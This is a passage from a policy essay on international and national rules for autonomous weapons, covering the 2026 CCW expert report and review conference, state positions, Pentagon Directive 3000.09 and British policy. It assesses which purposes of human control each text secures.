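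Human Rights Watch also reports that the text now refers only to international humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. This loss may be smaller than it sounds, because the chair's summary uses the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", and each government can decide whether that includes human rights law. The United States had proposed the phrase, and Norway thought it meant much the same as the draft.

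The adopted report still affirms that compliance requires human involvement, restricts weapons that can't comply with the law, and includes measures for a weapon's whole life cycle and for responsibility. Without the compromises, there would probably have been no agreed text.

On the last day, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey explained how it reads the text. It said that the text doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase, and that the phrase "control and human judgement" creates no legal standard beyond existing law. It also understood the clause on changes to a weapon's mission to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has already authorised. Under that reading, B may search for, select and attack targets for an hour without further human approval, as long as a person authorised this in advance.

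### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group passed its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. The conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The instrument could be a binding protocol, as Anews reported, or something weaker. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations refused the word "negotiate".

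This is still more than states agreed to at the previous review conference, in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recounts that they agreed only to spend ten days of the following year considering proposals and elaborating "possible measures". The group is now working toward an instrument and has an agreed set of elements to start from.

Russia argues that existing law fully applies to these weapons and sees no convincing case for adding restrictions in advance. It also expects the weapons to reduce war's harm to civilians. It accepts human control as a means of obeying the law, but wants each state to choose the form. If Russia is right about the weapons' accuracy, a strict rule could lead to more deaths, as Kahn's argument from civilians' dignity also implies. Russia's position doesn't include a way for other states to tell whether a government's chosen form of control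 is real.

The United States opposed a binding agreement too. Judging by its interventions in September, it seems to think that the existing rules on attacks already contain the necessary duties, and that a list of fixed measures could require things that commanders can't do in some battles. Israel, which also opposed the proposed route to a treaty, wants rules to specify a lawful outcome and leave the decision-making process open. That approach fits the purpose of correction reasonably well, because accuracy is an outcome, but it can't accommodate the recognition argument from dignity, which is entirely about the process.

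About 100 states supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations. In September, Austria had argued that states need a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons before many national interpretations undermine the law. It had also argued that another round of discussion would not settle the questions still open after years of talks.

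The ICRC accepts that existing law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It argues that people must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, and that the measures in the draft were a minimum, not options to choose from. It regretted the outcome in November and still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. It also pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

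That number overstates how many governments were ready to act through the CCW. In September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, but only 70 of them were parties to the convention, just over half of its 128 parties. The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection can block a mandate. States that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could then name dignity as a purpose and ban weapons that target people. But the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join, just as the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban.

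### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Some national rules are more specific than the UN text. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". In 2018 the American delegation told the expert group that the word is deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. The required judgement also concerns the use of force in general, so deciding to launch munition B can count even if nobody sees the vehicle it attacks.

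The directive is much stricter about fail-safes. Testing must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Its controls must show trained operators its status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements don't guarantee B a working link, but a copy of B that kept searching beyond its authorised hour would break the rule.

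Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before the military fields them. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases and crewed vehicles by targeting objects rather than people. Gun A would therefore be exempt if it shot at drones, but would need review if the army used it against people near the fence. This distinction protects dignity a little, though only indirectly, because a person at least considers whether the army should have a weapon that targets people. The review slows adoption, sometimes by years, but doesn't slow attacks by weapons that have passed it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

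On accountability, the directive requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. It does little to settle who is responsible when a strike goes wrong despite their care. Deveraux's proposed reporting system is partly meant to address that question.

In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The ministry opposed requiring live supervision in every case because a ship might have to fire at a hypersonic missile before anyone could react. It committed itself to clear human responsibility and reliable systems, but not to a minimum time for decisions or to having a person decide about the people under attack.

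The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, lists "appropriate levels of human judgement" beside "significant" and "effective" control, as if all three belonged on one scale. They are hard to rank because an operator can have effective control over B's off switch without being able to judge its targets.

### Texts against purposes

In the table, "secured" means a text requires roughly the minimum needed for a purpose, even if the text isn't binding. The entries for the adopted report are based on the chair's summary, Human Rights Watch's account and what delegations said at the session.

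| Text | Correction | Fail-safe | Accountability | Slowing | Dignity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, December 2025 | Partly secured: legal assessment, which may end at launch | Partly secured: deactivation or a self-acting limit | Partly secured: investigation, but no duty to keep records | Partly secured: limit on engagements | Partly secured: ethical considerations |
| Draft, July 2026 | Partly secured: adds reliability, drops the limit to military objects | Partly secured: similar measures | Secured: adds traceability and explainability | Partly secured: limit on engagements | Partly secured: ethical considerations |
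| Adopted report, September 2026 | Partly secured: human judgement, possibly only before launch | Partly secured: people set the mission's limits | Partly secured: responsibility without traceability | Absent | Absent |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Partly secured: testing and undefined "appropriate" judgement | Secured: stop or ask when outside the limits | Partly secured: duty of care | Absent during attacks | Absent |
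| British policy, 2022 | Partly secured: involvement may come in advance | Partly secured: reliability | Partly secured: clear human responsibility | Absent | Absent |

The Pentagon's rules secure fail-safe best, perhaps because an army wants to be able to stop weapons that might attack its own soldiers. All of these texts secure slowing poorly. None requires a pause between one automated attack and the next, even though diplomats are familiar with the fear of escalation and the ICRC (2026) lists it among its main concerns about autonomous weapons.

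Program C doesn't appear in the table because most of these rules don't cover decision-support systems, however briefly an analyst looks at each target.

### Should rules leave the purpose unstated?

Vague wording has advantages. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase "meaningful human control" with letting diplomats talk without first settling where automation ends and autonomy begins. Vague wording also allows for differences between weapons, since a rule that suited B might leave gun A's base undefended. The September report is some evidence that vagueness works, because Ukraine and Russia were at war and still both took part in talks that ended in consensus on a text about weapons.

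A more precise adjective would not solve the problem either. Article 36 (2016) answered critics of "meaningful" by pointing out that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" all leave the same question open. The American and British policies support this point, since their term, "appropriate", gives a designer no more guidance than "meaningful" does.

Armies can apply the same rule differently if it doesn't say what human control is for. Suppose two armies buy munition B under a rule that requires "control and human judgement". One thinks the rule is about correcting mistakes, so it fits a jam-resistant link and forbids attacks without it. The other thinks the rule is about accountability, so it trains its commanders, stores their launch orders and lets B search for an hour alone. Both can sincerely report that they comply. If each relies on the other's report, the second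 army's neighbours will wrongly believe that it can call B off.

Ukraine's delegate told the group that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but states should choose it with their "eyes open". He also warned that some actors could exploit a missing definition to act against the letter and spirit of the law. Sri Lanka had a similar concern about the term "operational context", which an army could invoke to lower its standard of control mid-battle. Neither could point to a case because the text was new, but stand-ins and overloaded reviewers in other fields give their concern some support.

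States could keep the means flexible and still name the purposes. The American proposals in September include measures that serve three of them: cancelling an engagement where feasible (correction), neutralising a weapon (fail-safe) and keeping a responsible chain of command (accountability). A government that offers those measures has little reason to reject an instrument that names their purposes. The instrument could then let a state use B without a link if the state records which purpose the operator can no longer serve and what will serve it instead. Russia might still refuse, because other states could check compliance with a stated purpose.

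Slowing would be harder to include because a duty to wait could put a defender at a disadvantage. Dignity would be harder because governments that regard the existing law as sufficient have no reason to accept an extra requirement that a person decide about each group of people. The experts could name correction, fail-safe and accountability, which have a chance of consensus by 2028, and record that they did not agree on slowing and dignity. States that want those two could pursue them in a separate treaty, without first arguing over whether "control and human judgement" already included them.
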